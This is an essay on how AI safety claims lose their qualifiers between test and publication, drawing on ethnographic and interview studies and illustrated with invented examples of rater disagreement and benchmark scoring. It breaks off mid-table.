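# How Safety Claims Are Made in AI Development: What Ethnographic and Interview Studies Show

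## What a safety claim is and how social researchers study one

A safety claim is a statement, made to support a decision or inform outsiders, that the risk from an AI system is absent, low or acceptable. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and regulators, customers and journalists rely on them. The claims rest on tests, whose results are usually less clear than the published statement. In the 1970s, sociologists and anthropologists began observing laboratories to record how natural scientists turned uncertain results into accepted statements. Researchers now use similar methods to study AI practitioners, the people whose jobs include building, testing or documenting AI systems. They want to know what doubts practitioners had when they judged the results, and how many of those doubts were reported to readers. A claim's qualifiers are the words and figures that limit it,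 such as its test conditions, its margin of error or a note that some experts disagreed.

### From a test result to a published sentence

In an invented example, a company releases a chatbot and writes that "the model rarely gives dangerous advice". Work on that claim began months earlier, when a team had to choose which harm to test for. Dangerous advice could concern suicide, explosives, investments or medicine. The team had six weeks and could hire some nurses, so it chose advice about medicines, covering doses, interactions and when to stop taking a drug. The test left out the other dangers, but the published claim still says "dangerous advice".

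Staff then write 1,000 questions in English, each complete in itself and answered by a single reply. Real users ask in fragments, across twenty messages, and in many languages. This raises worries about what testers call construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures, in this case whether bad answers about medicines can represent dangerous advice in general. External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test.

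Three nurses read every answer and mark it safe or dangerous. All three mark the same 12 answers as dangerous, two of the three mark another 18, and only one nurse marks another 50. The team goes by majority vote, so it counts 30 dangerous answers and computes a rate of 3 per cent. For the same set of answers, the rate would have been 1.2 per cent if the team had required all three nurses to agree, and 8 per cent if it had counted every answer that any nurse marked as dangerous.

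Inter-rater agreement is how often people labelling the same item give it the same label. Any two nurses here agree on about 95.5 per cent of answers, but because almost all the answers are safe, nurses who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would still agree on about 92.2 per cent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the gain over chance by the largest gain possible: (0.955 − 0.922) / (1 − 0.922), or about 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), which draws on published results from AI breast-cancer screening among other data, argues more generally that evaluations comparing AI with experts often ignore how far the experts disagree. Where they disagree a lot, the usual scores may not distinguish an expert from someone labelling at random.

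The 3 per cent also has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, because the staff could have written a different set of 1,000 questions. This margin does not reflect the disagreement among the nurses or the decision to test only medicines.

People then summarise the result. An engineer's internal note gives the rate, the majority rule, the language of the questions and the previous model's rate of 5 per cent. A manager's slide has "3 per cent, improved". The writer of the public document, who has one line for the subject, writes "rarely". None of them has lied. Executives decide whether 3 per cent is good enough for release, with the old model and a competitor's launch date in mind. If users ask a million such questions a day and the test result carries over, 3 per cent means 30,000 dangerous answers a day. Whether that is rare depends on what one compares it with, which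 can't be determined from the nurses' labels.

### The tests and the documents

The nurses' exercise is a small benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. Because the items stay the same, a developer can compare this year's model with last year's. But no model is tested on what the items leave out, and a model can improve on the items without improving much elsewhere.

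Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. A red-teamer might pose as a pharmacist, or ask for a story in which a character explains an overdose. Teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that judges say produced a harmful output. The rate depends on how hard the attackers tried as well as on the model. An uplift study, by contrast, is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system.

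A model card is a short document that states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Developers usually publish it alongside the model, for people deciding whether to build something with it.

A system card is the safety document that leading developers publish with a new model. It has sections on benchmarks, red-teaming and other tests. Some frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, also write risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models pose and why.

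### Disagreement about the word "safety"

People who work on AI disagree about what safety covers. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American policy texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as keeping the risks of ordinary use within an acceptable limit, and counts discrimination as a harm. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Engineers often use safety to mean reliability, meaning that the system does what its makers specified, every time, under the conditions they planned for.

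The disagreement is partly about whose danger counts. Much of the discussion at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 was about threats to humanity as a whole. US Vice President Kamala Harris asked there whether it is not also existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, a sociologists' term for something that several groups can use together while understanding it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, put civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity under one heading. This looseness lets specialists who share few assumptions work on the same document, but it also lets a reader mistake a claim about one danger for a claim about another. For example, the invented company tested advice on medicines, but an official who reads "rarely gives dangerous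 advice" may think it refers to nerve agents.

### Watching people and asking them

Ethnographers spend extended time among the people they study and record what those people do as well as what they say. The best-known example in science began in 1975, when the French philosopher Bruno Latour joined a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California for two years. He wrote up the results with the sociologist Steve Woolgar in *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which includes, near the beginning, notes of a brief exchange between two scientists. One shouts from his office to ask whether any clinical group has reported tumour cells producing a certain hormone. The other has read it in some conference abstracts, which presented it as a well-known fact. The first asks what the evidence was. The second replies that the group saw an increase in something and attributed it to the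 hormone, but he is not sure that they tested for biological activity directly. The first suggests trying it in the following Monday's assay.

In under a minute, a "well-known fact" became something to check on Monday. Neither man would have been likely to mention the exchange to an interviewer a year later. Long observation lets researchers record doubts that people voice at work and then forget. But Latour observed only one laboratory, so his notes cannot show how common such exchanges are elsewhere. He could not follow the technical content of the papers at first, and the scientists told him that he was missing the point by fussing over the writing. People may also behave differently in front of an observer, and an AI company may replace its models several times during a two-year study.

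An interview study uses recorded conversations with practitioners, so it captures their accounts of their work and not the work itself. But it reaches much further, to dozens of companies, to decisions already made, and to staff who have left and feel freer to talk. Sociologists disagree about how much these accounts reveal about conduct. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, argue that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and they call inferring conduct from talk the attitudinal fallacy. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, describes a related division between researchers who treat an interview as a window onto events elsewhere and those who treat it as something the two people in the room construct together.

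Suppose a tester at the invented company tells an interviewer, "We always report disagreement among raters." Her statement is good evidence of what she thinks testers should do, but weaker evidence of what her team does. The interviewer can judge this better by comparing the transcript with the published document.

Most social research on AI developers consists of interviews. Long observation is rare, partly because companies seldom let researchers in. When a study finds that a team dropped a margin of error, the researcher seldom saw it happen and usually relied on somebody's memory of dropping it or on a comparison of two documents.

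### How statements lose their qualifiers

Latour found it odd that about twenty-five people spent some $1.5 million a year to produce forty papers. He and Woolgar came to see the laboratory's work as a struggle over the wording of statements, which they sorted into five types. The table shows their scale alongside the invented claim.

| Type | In Latour and Woolgar's laboratory | At the invented company |
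|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, mostly at the end of papers or in private talk | "Maybe the new model is better on medicines." |
| 2 | A claim worded so as to draw attention to the state of the evidence | "The labels suggest fewer dangerous answers, but the nurses split on many." |
| 3 | An assertion with a source or comment attached | "The safety team reported a rate of 3 per cent." |
| 4 | A bare assertion, typical of textbooks | "The model rarely gives dangerous advice." |
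| 5 | Something so accepted that nobody states it | A customer builds a pharmacy service on the model and never raises the question. |

Latour and Woolgar call the attached comments modalities, meaning statements about other statements, and most qualifiers are modalities. Writing that researchers "reported" the structure of a hormone to be X leaves room for doubt, while writing that the structure is X presents it as settled. Scientists try to get colleagues to drop the modalities when citing their work, and they put modalities back on other people's findings. When one scientist described an assay, a colleague objected that melatonin was known to have the same effect and asked how he could be sure he was not just measuring melatonin. The objection turned an unstated assumption into an open question. The first scientist answered that he did not believe the melatonin data.

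Latour and Woolgar followed one of the laboratory's papers, on a substance that inhibits growth hormone in rats, through the later literature. It received 62 citations between 1974 and 1977. In 31 cases the citing scientists simply used the conclusion as a fact. Four papers added new data that confirmed it, and one raised doubts about an assay. Most statements are less successful and remain claims that nobody takes up. Rival laboratories could obtain the substance, run the assay and publish what they found. By contrast, readers of the AI claim containing the word "rarely" usually have neither the test questions nor the nurses' labels, so the qualifiers can disappear without outsiders getting a chance to restore them.

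Latour and Woolgar warn that a statement's wording does not determine how fact-like it is. A reference can remind readers that fallible people did the work, or it can make a bare assertion look well supported. Similarly, a developer who prints a margin of error may be admitting doubt or making a weak test look rigorous. Readers need the context to tell which, so their scale is not a simple measure of honesty.

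A claim can carry more qualifiers in a scientific paper than in advice to government, or fewer. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) examined the computer models that guided the British government during the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, using 24 interviews and a reading of papers, policy documents and inquiry reports. The hedges on claims about the models depended on the audience. In a scientific paper, modellers wrote that their simulation could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A report to a government department the following year, which shared an author with the paper, described predictions for single farms as too uncertain to be of much use. By contrast, the government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling projected "what the outcome would be" under different control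 measures, while a journal article described the model as a way to explore the expected effects.

### Epistemic cultures

Latour and Woolgar describe what happens to a statement within one laboratory. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared two laboratories, one in molecular biology and one in high-energy physics, and asked why they produced knowledge so differently. Her answer was that they had different epistemic cultures, meaning shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, by Kruse and Silvast, quotes her definition of these as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". They include instruments, methods and habits of checking, which Knorr Cetina calls machineries. On Kruse and Silvast's reading, a different machinery would have produced different knowledge.

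AI companies hire from several such cultures. Someone trained in computer security may regard a single successful break-in as a complete finding, since an attacker needs only one hole. A statistician will ask how many attempts it took and what share succeeded. A social scientist on the ethics staff may give weight to the testimony of a few people harmed by the system, which the statistician would call anecdote. These three people can disagree about what the invented company has learned from its 30 bad answers.

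Kruse and Silvast are interested in what happens when knowledge moves between such groups. Kruse followed forensic evidence through the criminal justice system, where crime scene technicians, laboratory scientists and lawyers all handle it and understand it differently. She uses the term alignment work for the continuous effort of carrying knowledge between groups while the groups themselves stay the same. A safety finding also passes between groups, from testers to managers to lawyers to the people who write the public document. Knorr Cetina also meant her concept as a theory of society at large, but it is less useful for that purpose. Kruse and Silvast note that others criticised this ambition and that few researchers have used the concept that way.

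### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers, officers and politicians came to believe or disbelieve figures for the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he proposed that uncertainty about a piece of knowledge follows a curve with a dip in the middle. The people who make the knowledge are fairly uncertain about it, because they have seen the awkward results and the judgement calls. Committed users, who depend on the knowledge but had no hand in making it, are the least uncertain. Uncertainty rises again among people who are hostile to the technology or attached to a rival one. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, was in this last group. He supported bomber aircraft and made the doubtful accuracy of missiles a campaign issue. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect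 the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it.

In the invented company, the nurses and the engineer who sat with them would be the worried makers, and the sales staff would be at the bottom of the trough. This picture may be too neat. An unsigned post by an academic reading group, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objected that the horizontal axis mixes distance from the work with political views. Distance explains why a user knows less than a maker, but Goldwater's doubts had more to do with his politics.

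The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised more serious difficulties after observing and interviewing climate modellers. Climate models are built at many sites, and the same scientists often both build and use them, so it is hard to place a person on the curve. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at spotting their own models' faults. Both difficulties may well apply to AI, where a test team can build one benchmark and use ten others on trust, and where a developer has reasons to think well of its own model.

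A user can also become too confident for more than one reason. In MacKenzie's account, the user never learned of the doubts. The makers may also have kept their doubts to themselves. Several of the modellers whom Christley and colleagues interviewed feared they would lose influence if they were candid, and one remarked, "It's very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start." One person who used the models assumed that some scientists had already checked them. The remedies differ because better explanation helps a user who has not heard of a doubt but does little about a maker who has decided not to mention it.

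### Origins and truth

Describing how a safety claim was made does not show that it is false. Every claim, true or false, has a history of choices, compromises and wording, and sociologists of science try to explain accepted and rejected findings by the same kinds of causes. Latour later complained that people took his field to be denying reality. He thought science studies had "added reality to science, not withdrawn any from it", by showing the instruments and skill that facts depend on.

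In *Reading Response*, Loukissas (2006) objects that MacKenzie undermines the engineers' claim to neutral fact but offers no way of choosing between interpretations, which might leave MacKenzie's own claims as baseless as theirs. The objection has some force against anyone who stops at the social history, but MacKenzie grants, as Loukissas records, that the material world "cannot simply be shaped at will". MacKenzie's material also shows that little follows from doubt alone, since advocates used the same uncertainty about missile accuracy to argue for bombers, for cancelling a new missile and for building larger warheads.

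The foot-and-mouth case shows what kind of evidence would settle such a question. The chief scientific adviser pointed to a graph on which the epidemic fell much as the model had predicted under wider and faster culling. It is useful to know that he had a policy to defend, but that does not show whether the culling worked. The dates are more direct evidence. According to a later review quoted by Christley and colleagues, new infections peaked between 19 and 21 March, before the tougher measures began, so those measures could not have caused the initial fall. For the invented chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be a second panel of nurses, questions in other languages, or records of what users were told after release. Researchers can use the history of the claim to decide which of these checks to run first, and the 50 answers that worried only one nurse would be a sensible place to start.

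## Two development teams observed at work

Two field studies describe teams building AI systems from the inside. In 2017, a Cornell University researcher worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American internet company. In late 2023, a master's student joined the AI laboratory of a diplomacy foundation in Belgrade as a paid intern. The company's team wanted to predict which customers would cancel and which borrowers would get a loan, while the foundation's laboratory wanted to produce reports from conferences. Neither team built frontier models or worked mainly on safety, so the studies are evidence of how people come to trust doubtful results in general. A wrong prediction at the company usually led to a wasted phone call, and people may treat doubt differently when a mistake can injure someone.

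### A corporate team in 2017

For *Trust in Data Science* (2018), Passi and Jackson studied a company they call DeepNetwork, which sold goods and media online and owned more than 100 smaller companies. Passi applied for a job there, passed the technical interviews and worked in the core data science team of eight to eleven people from June to November 2017. He led two projects, which the paper leaves out, and took part in several others. The study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. His job gave him access to ordinary meetings but made business staff reluctant to criticise the team in front of him.

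Passi and Jackson describe four tensions in the team's work. Staff disagreed about what numbers meant, how far to trust intuition, which data to believe, and whether they could rely on a model that nobody could explain. These disagreements arose in two projects for the company's subsidiaries.

### What "30 per cent" meant

One subsidiary sold online customer-management services to dentists, vets, car businesses and others, and wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. Two data scientists had built competing models. One used two years of monthly subscription records and was about 20 per cent accurate. The other used records of which parts of the service customers had opened, and reached about 30 per cent, although the company overwrote those records every day and so had little history. Martin, the director of data science, was disappointed in both. A business analyst at the subsidiary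 had hoped for 80 or 90 per cent.

The scores did not rise over the following months, but the data scientists became less unhappy with them. They began to stress how hard the task was, since a customer may leave because the boss said so, and no dataset records that. They also began comparing 30 per cent with knowing nothing instead of with 100. The models had labelled each customer as likely or unlikely to cancel, which drew attention to every wrong label. The team then replaced the labels with a list of customers ranked by their probability of leaving. Martin said that this would "deemphasize the 30%" and turn the discussion to how the business could use a low score.

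Whether 30 per cent was a poor result depends on what it measured, and people on the project had at least four quantities in mind.

| Quantity | What it measures | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the customers the model flagged, the share who left | The project's "accuracy" score, as a footnote defines it |
| Overall accuracy | Of all customers, the share the model classified correctly | Apparently the data science team's project manager |
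| Recall | Of the customers who left, the share the model had flagged | The subsidiary's chief technology officer |
| Specificity | Of the customers who stayed, the share the model had left alone | The data scientists, when tuning their models |

The project manager, Daniel, complained that when business staff heard "90 per cent accuracy" they thought the flagged customers were 90 per cent certain to leave. He said they were forgetting that a prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. But if the score measured precision, as described in the footnote, the business staff had understood it roughly correctly. Daniel seems to have been thinking of overall accuracy, and Passi and Jackson use "accuracy" for both measures.

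The subsidiary's chief technology officer cared most about recall. He imagined his staff contacting 2,700 customers a month when 500 were about to leave, and said it would be "gold" if the 2,700 included all 500. The precision of such a list is 500 / 2,700, or about 19 per cent, which is no better than the weaker of the two models. So a score that dismayed an analyst might have satisfied an executive in the same company, provided that the model missed few of the people who left. Precision does not measure how many of them a model misses. The data scientists tuned for specificity, so that staff would not waste calls on contented customers. Passi and Jackson present this as serving both aims. But a model that flags customers more cautiously usually misses more of those who leave, so the choice probably lowered recall, the executive's first priority.

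Passi and Jackson noticed during the fieldwork that staff generally took disappointing numbers apart and put them in context, but often passed on satisfactory numbers at face value. The analysis of the 30 per cent was honest, and the task was hard. But a team that looks for qualifiers only when a score is bad will publish its good scores without them. This habit seems the most likely of the study's findings to carry over to safety testing.

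### Results that matched intuition

In June 2017 the data scientists presented the cancellation models to two of the subsidiary's analysts. They showed the predictions and a list of the customer attributes that had weighed most in the models' calculations, such as how much a customer used the service. Within minutes the analysts called the results useful. During the hour-long meeting, the performance scores came up once and nobody opened a customer's account to check a prediction. Martin asked whether the list matched the analysts' gut feeling. One of them replied that it definitely did, because the company already focused on those things.

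The other analyst asked why an attribute that the company thought important was missing from the top ten. Daniel suggested that the company might already be acting on it. For instance, if staff ring every customer who stops opening emails and persuade most of them to stay, unopened emails no longer predict a cancellation. This explanation is reasonable and may have been right, but it could be given for any missing attribute, so the team could count expected attributes in the model's favour without counting missing ones against it. The team could possibly have tested the explanation, at least for attributes in the subscription data, by checking whether the missing attribute carried more weight in the older of the 24 monthly datasets. Passi and Jackson describe no such test. The analysts agreed to try the predictions in a pilot.

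Too close a match could also count against a model. On another project, business staff rejected a model because its results agreed completely with what they already knew and gave them "no new information". A model's results therefore had to match what staff knew closely enough to seem sound but differ enough to seem useful, and nobody appears to have decided in advance how close the match should be.

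### Credit scores near 500

The other subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold this information to lenders and dealers. It wanted to predict which of these people, known in the trade as leads, a dealer would finance. Max, the data scientist on the project, noticed that more than 50,000 of them earned over $5,000 a month. He thought this must be an error, since people with such incomes should not need a special loan, and he proposed to fix the data before doing anything else. Martin and DeepNetwork's chief technology officer objected that people on good salaries also run up debts and go bankrupt, and Martin told him not to fix anything. Their knowledge of borrowers probably kept Max from changing a lot of correct data.

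The credit scores caused more trouble. The subsidiary had them for only about 100,000 of its million leads, and only as ranges. Suppliers drew the ranges differently, so a person with a score of 490 might appear under 476–525 in one supplier's data and under 451–500 in another's. Business staff then suggested that Max simply sort the leads into two groups, above and below 500, because market analysis and word of mouth suggested that dealers were very likely to finance people who scored above 500. But a great many leads were in the 476–525 range, so their scores could have been on either side. Every method he tried for assigning them to a group made the model less accurate. He eventually deleted them all, and the model reached 76 per cent accuracy.

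Anyone relying on that figure would need to know about the deletion, because the excluded leads were the ones closest to the dealers' cut-off. They would also need to know that the figure was again a precision, meaning that 76 per cent of the leads the model placed above 500 belonged there. Passi and Jackson call this better than chance, which they put at 50 per cent, but it should be compared with the share of leads above 500 in the data that remained. If that share was 70 per cent, a program that placed every lead above 500 would have had a precision of 70 per cent.

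Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, evidently describe the same project under different pseudonyms, since some of the interview quotations match almost word for word. They focus on how the question changed before the modelling began. The subsidiary's manager wanted leads of better "quality", so that dealers would keep buying them. The two teams took quality to mean that a particular dealer would finance the lead. Few dealers shared their decisions, however, so the teams settled for predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each replacement was sensible given the data, but even a perfect final model would have predicted credit scores rather than dealers' loyalty.

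In their account of the case, Passi and Barocas mention neither the 76 per cent nor the deletion. They report that on leads in the disputed range the models did slightly better than a coin flip at best. The two results are compatible because the 76 per cent figure excludes those leads. But because ethnographers also choose which figures to print, someone who read only one of the papers would get a different impression of the model from someone who read only the other.

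### A model that nobody could explain

Max had used a neural network and could not say why it rated one person above another. The subsidiary's project manager recalled that Max presented it to the business team in a short PowerPoint with some figures and the name of a technique. The manager felt that Max was asking the team whether they liked the numbers, and they did not. Max did explain how neural networks work in general, but the team wanted the reasons for particular decisions. He considered those unimportant, and gave the example of a child who learns to say "hi" back without anyone asking why.

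Martin proposed what he called implicit trust with explicit verification. The business side would accept the model for the time being, both sides would run a real-world trial, and he would happily call the project a failure if the trial showed no benefit. The offer was fair, and the trial would have provided better evidence than any explanation, since a model can predict poorly even when the account of its reasoning is persuasive. The business team turned it down because, without an explanation, they did not trust the model enough even for a pilot. Max went back to work on the model, and according to Passi and Barocas the company eventually halted the project. The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst thought the task itself was the problem, saying that people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for a thousand.

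The cancellation model went to a pilot with a score of 30 per cent, while the loan model was rejected with 76 per cent. The tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly. In the meetings, the loan model was presented with formulas and the cancellation model with a list of attributes that the analysts recognised from their own work, though the list did not show that any prediction was correct.

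### A conference-reporting system in Belgrade

*Capturing the Unobservable in AI Development* (Wu, 2024) describes the AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. Wu observed the laboratory from October to December 2023, on two visits to Belgrade and in online meetings. It had spent about two years on a system that transcribes recordings of conference sessions and summarises the transcripts. Some versions also had a chatbot that answered questions about the event. Wu uses three episodes to argue for placing researchers in laboratories to keep a running record of decisions, which he calls an ethnographic audit trail.

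The first episode concerns the foundation's director, who had written a master's thesis in 1992 on a rule-based AI system for assigning legal responsibility after environmental accidents. He had wanted ever since to build software that would carry information through a diplomat's working day. So when the foundation began to experiment with language models, he asked for a chain of models, each passing its output to the next, rather than a transcription or summarising tool. To build it, the laboratory had to describe reporting as a fixed series of steps. The human reporters who had previously covered these events could look up anything unclear, email a panellist or ask a colleague, but none of that fitted into the chain. A later description of the system would presumably list its components and what each one does, but would be less likely to mention that nobody now checks doubtful passages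 with the speaker, which a diplomat relying on the summary might want to know.

The laboratory then had to decide what a summary should contain. It consulted a linguist, who divided conversation into questions and answers and taught the developers to recognise different kinds of question, and a debater, who treated answers as arguments made of key points and supporting facts. The developers instructed the system to extract points and facts from each speaker's remarks. The foundation's lead reporter wanted instead to read only what was new, because she had covered the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, for years and knew its usual messages. Her request became a subject for further research. Wu drew flowcharts of how panel discussions proceed, based on the handful he had attended, and wrote a script to make a model follow them.

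A technical document could truthfully describe the system as extracting key points and supporting facts without mentioning that a debater had supplied this idea of a key point and a reporter had wanted something different. Wu considers it irrelevant whether the linguist and the debater were right about conversation. That is fair for his own argument, that developers build particular people's views into a model, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses the summaries. A delegate may read out a prepared statement that answers no question and makes no argument, and a system that looks for arguments could summarise it badly.

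The last episode is the closest to a safety problem. The chatbot's retrieval software cut the transcripts into short passages, found those closest in meaning to a user's question, and passed them to a language model, which wrote the answer. The laboratory's manager kept returning to one example, a passage in which Donald Trump calls for a wall on the southern border. If Trump was president at the time, the passage probably gives the official American position; otherwise it gives his own. A short passage may not show whether he was in office, so the chatbot could present one person's opinion as a government's policy, and a diplomat might act on it. The laboratory began a new round of experiments to address this in December 2023 and had not finished them when Wu wrote.

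The version that answered questions about the 2023 UN General Assembly had a button that showed the retrieved paragraphs. Wu says this let users judge the quality of an answer. The button probably helps users catch invented claims, but it would help less in the manager's example, because the missing information lies outside the paragraph the user sees.

The manager always described this as a problem of system performance. A report on the project might say that the team improved retrieval without mentioning the worry about misstating a country's position. The episode shows that developers may discuss a possible harm without calling it one, and an auditor who searched the minutes for "risk" or "ethics" would miss the discussion. Wu goes further and concludes that every design decision about an AI model is both technical and ethical, which one example cannot establish.

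Wu did not compare his notes with the foundation's published documents. He bases his view of what documents omit on earlier studies of scientific writing, which found that authors tend to tidy up their accounts of how they reached a decision. The omissions in all three episodes are therefore likely, but he has not demonstrated them.

### Who decided that a system was good enough

At DeepNetwork, the data scientists who built the models had to persuade another group that could refuse them. This group knew the customers well, controlled the budget for acting on predictions and had little interest in statistics. The data scientists compared their results with what the business already knew, presented them in a form that made errors less conspicuous, and offered a pilot as the final test. In Wu's account of Belgrade, nobody had a comparable right to refuse, except perhaps the director. The laboratory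 asked colleagues what they wanted and then judged the output itself, and Wu mentions no target score. The developers knew the system's faults better than anyone else in the organisation and kept working on those faults while other people used the system.

The Belgrade developers resemble the makers in MacKenzie's certainty trough, who doubt their work more than its users do. DeepNetwork fits the pattern less well, because its developers grew comfortable with 30 per cent while an analyst receiving their work was still talking about his disappointment in late October. On the loan project, the intended users had the most doubts. They may have been harder to convince because they could compare the results with their own experience and would have had to bear the consequences of any mistakes. Readers of a public safety claim seldom have such experience and cannot reject the model.

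The data scientists defended their weak model mainly by arguing that some correct predictions are better than none. This is a good argument for ringing the customers on a list. It would also be a good argument for running a safety test that caught 30 per cent of a model's dangerous answers, since the developer could repair the faults it found. But the developer could not conclude from the test that few dangerous answers remained.

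### More recent observations

The DeepNetwork team trained its own small models on tables of customer records, and the Belgrade laboratory connected language models to each other. In more recent fieldwork, researchers have watched teams use models to produce reference data and grade results, tasks that people had mostly done before.

For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) spent a month in a computer vision laboratory at a North American university. One group wanted to predict how a pair of dancers would move next. It had videos from the internet but no measurements of the dancers' bodies, so it used software to estimate their positions in three dimensions and trained its model on the estimates. One researcher called this dataset a "pseudo ground truth". Ground truth is the usual term for the correct answers against which developers score a model. Here a high score would show that the model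 agreed with the estimates, including their errors. The group also turned the predicted movements into animations and looked at them, which can reveal an impossible pose but is a poor way to detect a small, regular error. The word "pseudo" acknowledges that the data are estimates, but a later user of the dataset could easily drop it.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), a study of a university team, comes closer to the way developers evaluate chatbots for safety. The first author joined the team for 12 weeks between June and August 2025, observed it for about 71 hours and could read its internal messages. The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise university staff on teaching. They wanted examples of good advice from the university's teaching consultants to train the model and evaluate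 it.

The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording might have damaged the trust between consultants and the staff who came to them. They staged four conversations, but these were too few and took too much work to clean. They then built a program that simulated a lecturer with a problem, and paid 18 experts to type replies to it. This produced more than 130 dialogues, still too few for training, so they had another 1,000 generated artificially on the same pattern. They did not have time to check the artificial dialogues directly, so they looked only at how the chatbot performed after training on them.

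Grading also passed from the experts to the developers. Six experts helped revise the criteria for a good answer in three 90-minute workshops. The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers against these criteria, but this proved too tedious because each rating meant reading a whole conversation and writing a justification. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had given them a fair idea of what the experts would say. They also used a language model as a judge, and adjusted its instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and developers' own ratings. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, unless the team then tests the judge on ratings that were not used for the adjustment. The technical lead told the researcher that the judge's scores could also change when he added something to the prompt.

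The developers also changed the criteria in response to the scores. They were comparing their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and the technical lead explained that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, it was perhaps not important, and they would try another to see whether the two models differed. This is an efficient way to find differences but a risky basis for saying that one model is better, because when scores vary by chance, a team that tries enough criteria will find some on which its own model wins. Dropping these criteria also hides what both models do well and where the judge cannot tell them apart. In a safety test, a criterion on which every model scores perfectly might no longer matter, or the judge might be failing to apply it.

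Szymanski and colleagues warn that a single team at one university may not resemble teams in industry, where deadlines and incentives differ. The consultants said they would have been less willing to help a commercial company. The team could truthfully claim that it had evaluated its chatbot against criteria developed with teaching experts, but most readers would probably take this to mean that the experts had graded the answers.

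## Safety benchmarks: from disagreement among raters to a published score

Benchmark developers need people to decide which answers are good and which are harmful, much as the university team needed its teaching experts. But benchmark developers usually publish the test items and the answer key for anyone to use, so a company can support a safety claim with the judgements of a few raters it has never had contact with.

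For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and their work covered bias, toxicity, mental health and human well-being. The researchers found them mainly through professional contacts and social media, and five interviews cannot show how common a view is. But the developers could explain choices that readers cannot see in a published score.

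### Raters who could not agree

The university developer had mental health experts label the material for his benchmark. He told the researchers that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful in their own field. To help the experts agree, he held training sessions and large group discussions, which were very hard to schedule, and then had them label the material in several rounds.

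Discussion can raise agreement for good or bad reasons. It may clear up a difference in how two experts read the instructions, or one expert may give way to a more senior colleague. The final agreement figure can be the same in both cases, so readers would learn more if they also had the figure from before the discussion.

One of the industry developers, who had more than ten years' experience in evaluation, also saw disagreement as a fault to correct. He said that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. A label that raters can't apply consistently doesn't measure anything definite, but raters can also agree perfectly because they share a mistake. He had found poor agreement even in heavily cited image classification benchmarks, where anyone can check a label by looking at the picture, and he thought the problem was worse for safety.

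Another industry developer, who worked on pluralism, considered low agreement among raters informative. She pointed out that people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and thought a good benchmark would cover the full range of opinions rather than push raters to agree. But if a company learns that 40 per cent of people find an answer harmful, it still has to decide whether to release the model, and it cannot use the benchmark to determine whose opinion should count.

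Both developers seem to be right about different items. A nurse who misreads a dose has made a mistake that training should remove. Two people from different countries who disagree about an insult may each be right about how it would be received in their own country. The labels alone do not distinguish these cases, so a developer would have to ask raters for their reasons, which takes longer and costs more.

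There is some evidence that raters disagree about harm for reasons other than carelessness. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around prompts on which people disagree, with a record of who gave each rating. Raters' education and experience of toxic content helped explain the differences. *DisaBench* (2026), a smaller study of harms to disabled people, had a similar result: each of its four annotators gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own disability.

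### What happens when a developer drops the disputed items

In an invented example, two raters label 100 requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. A model passes if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. Each rater calls 50 of the requests harmful, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

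The developer drops the 20 disputed requests because they have no agreed answer. Model A fails 4 of the remaining 80, so its published failure rate is 5 per cent. With all 100 requests and the first rater's labels, Model A would have failed another 8, for a rate of 12 per cent. The second rater gave the opposite label to every disputed request, so by her labels Model A would have failed the other 12 instead, for a rate of 16 per cent.

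Model B fails 6 of the 80 requests the raters agreed on. On the disputed requests, its responses nearly always match the first rater's labels, so it fails 2 by his labels and 18 by hers.

| Answer key | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 agreed requests only | 5% | 7.5% |
| All 100, by the first rater's labels | 12% | 8% |
| All 100, by the second rater's labels | 16% | 24% |

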